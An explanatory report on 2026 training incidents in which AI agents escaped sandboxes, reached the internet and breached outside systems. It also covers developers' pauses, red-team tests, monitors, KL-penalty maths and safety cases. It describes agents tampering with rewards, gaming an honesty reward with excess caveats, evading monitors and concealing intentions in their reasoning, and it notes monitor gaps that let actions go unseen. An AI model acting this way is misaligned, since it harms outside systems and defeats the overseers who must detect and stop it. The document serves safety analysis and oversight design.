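According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and nobody stopped it by hand until about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A rule OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause any such activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that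 the alert was false.

### The pauses, and how training resumed

The September pause was OpenAI's second of the summer. OpenAI announced the first on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen isolation and extend monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that those upgrades were insufficient.

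Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the evaluation incidents. During the pause it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape or aggressively probe the environment. A similar classifier for its evaluations blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or a newer classifier.

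Anthropic had already interrupted training earlier in 2026. In February, it rolled back three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview to a checkpoint from before the model learned a bad habit. The model had begun addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding too many caveats, which earned it a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks.

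OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, with live internet access barred. Before resuming, it had teams of its own agents attack the training environment. According to company findings quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, though this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

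Outside confirmation is limited. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise in July and August by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings do not cover the expanded version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

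In November, OpenAI still held that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It also concluded that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models.

### Putting the constraint into the objective

Developers also try to make the agent less likely to attempt unsafe actions. The commonest constraint in language-model training is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference, the objective is

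maximise expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the agent's own outputs. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of drifting. For a single choice among actions, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(reward of a / β)

The exponential can never turn a positive probability into zero, so the drift penalty does not exclude any behaviour that the reference model might produce, and it can fail to discourage that behaviour. Suppose the reference model tries to bypass its network limits in 1 task out of 10,000, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 where ordinary behaviour earns 0. With β = 0.1, the exponential multiplies the odds of an attempt by about 22,000, so the best policy makes an attempt in 69% of tasks.

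Raising β to 0.5 brings this down to 0.07%, but it also holds back useful learning, because the drift penalty depends on how unusual an action is, regardless of whether it is safe. If the reference model uses a legitimate method in 1% of tasks and that method earns the same reward of 1, the best policy uses it 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1 and only 7% of the time with β = 0.5.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early example of training a language model with a separate cost for harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. They then trained the language model to be more helpful,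 using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit.

Their cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, so an average limit allows very safe answers to offset a harmful one. For example, nine answers at −1 and one at +9 average zero. With a cost that only counts unsafe events, as in the robot tasks, safe episodes can lower the average but can't bring it back to zero after an unsafe one. The consequences of a mistake also differ. A harmful answer in this kind of training goes to a scoring model and does little damage by itself, whereas an agent's command runs before anyone scores it.

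In the network example, a penalty of λ for each attempt makes the exponent (reward − λ × cost)/β. The table keeps β at 0.1 and shows why detection matters so much.

| Objective | Share of tasks with an attempt |
|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 0.01% |
| Reward and drift penalty only | 69% |
| Penalty of 1, every attempt detected | 0.01% |
| Penalty of 2, every attempt detected | about 1 in 220 million |
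| Penalty of 2, half of the reference model's attempts undetectable | 52% |

In the last row, nearly all the remaining attempts are of the kind the cost model misses. A larger penalty would not help, because it never applies to them. Real training stops well short of the best policy, so these percentages are not forecasts, but penalising the attempts a detector catches still pushes training towards those it misses.

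If a blocked action lowers the reward, the agent can increase its reward either by acting safely or by hiding unsafe actions from the classifier. Anthropic therefore modified its classifier for training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Dropping blocked episodes from the training data removes the direct pressure to hide, but the agent is still rewarded for unsafe attempts that the classifier misses.

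A similar concern applies to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Monitors check this reasoning for signs of trouble, and rewarding the model for innocent-looking reasoning could teach it to conceal its intentions. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and added technical safeguards to make this less likely.

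### When there is only one run

A developer usually makes a large training run only once, so they have to infer the variance between runs from smaller models or shorter runs. Even then, detecting a small gain can take about a hundred runs per arm, as the example from *What Broke & Why* showed.

Small models are a particularly poor guide to rare unsafe behaviour. If 20 small runs pass without an incident, the true incident rate for such runs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A small model may also lack the skill to find a gap that a large one would find, in which case even a thousand clean runs would be weak evidence about the large model.

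Evidence from larger agents is limited. ROME's violations recurred over multiple runs, so they were not due to a single unlucky seed, but that does not establish what share of runs would have them. *Let It Flow* also proposes an algorithm that assigns credit to whole stretches of interaction rather than to single tokens, and attributes steadier training on long tasks to it. The firewall revealed the mining, which steadier training would not have done.

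Anthropic ran a more controlled experiment on one possible cause by deliberately training a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations where another language model played the part of every tool, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

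Starting from the same model makes this a much better comparison than one between two different agents. However, it covers a single trained model rather than several trained with different random seeds, and the share of faulty environments was far higher than in a normal training mix. The result supports the claim that exploitable rewards can cause this behaviour, but does not show how often they do in ordinary training.

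Developers can learn somewhat more from a single large run by saving copies of the model and restarting training from them. Several short restarts from one copy, with and without a changed environment, would give a small sample of how training proceeds from that point, but would not show any differences that arose earlier. Sampling the same saved model many times takes even less compute, but it measures only the variability of one policy.

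### Safety cases before training

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, operators often have to argue that a system is safe before using it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to cover the development of AI systems, including training, as well as deployment.

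On 28 September 2026, eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model.

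The technical part of OpenAI's plan covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would clean up their training tasks, tune the graders to penalise exploiting the environment, and keep them from seeing the chain of thought. Developers would also repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with copies of the model saved during training, and store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.

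According to Bu Shuqing's article for Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, looks for weaknesses in the case's argument and makes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new finding that undermines the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

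OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring worked, but the automatic stop then failed. A safety case that traced each step from detection to shutdown, and tested the whole sequence with a staged alert, would have been more likely to expose that weakness beforehand.

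Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubts that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that it relies on listing risks, and a list covers only what its writers thought of. He also wants developers to treat an attempted unsafe action as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting how often a safety filter corrects a robot's actions serves the same purpose.

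Mowshowitz quotes a stricter objection from Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes that training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents, when it should train only if it can guarantee no interference with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if the possible damage were limited and the company paid for it, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. This is the choice between a hard and a soft constraint, with outsiders bearing part of the harm. Nobody can yet prove the guarantee Heelan wants for a capable agent with tools, and a developer who can't bound the damage can't set a sensible limit on it either, as the softer constraint would require.

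The usual response to doubts about containment is to add barriers, but this helps less when their failures are related. If an agent gets past each of two barriers in 1% of attempts, it gets past both in 1 attempt out of 10,000 only if the failures are independent. A shared fault can open both, and an agent that gets past the first barrier is likely to keep working on the second. In OpenAI's tests, agents did roughly this, escaping from a sandbox and then moving between systems.

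OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. When the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is a useful margin, but developers who build a monitor after an incident naturally make sure that it catches that incident, so the replay does not establish how well the system would detect a new kind of attempt.

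Outside assessors may provide a better check. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its safety cases, as well as its models and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo plans to test, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how those removals affect its conclusions.
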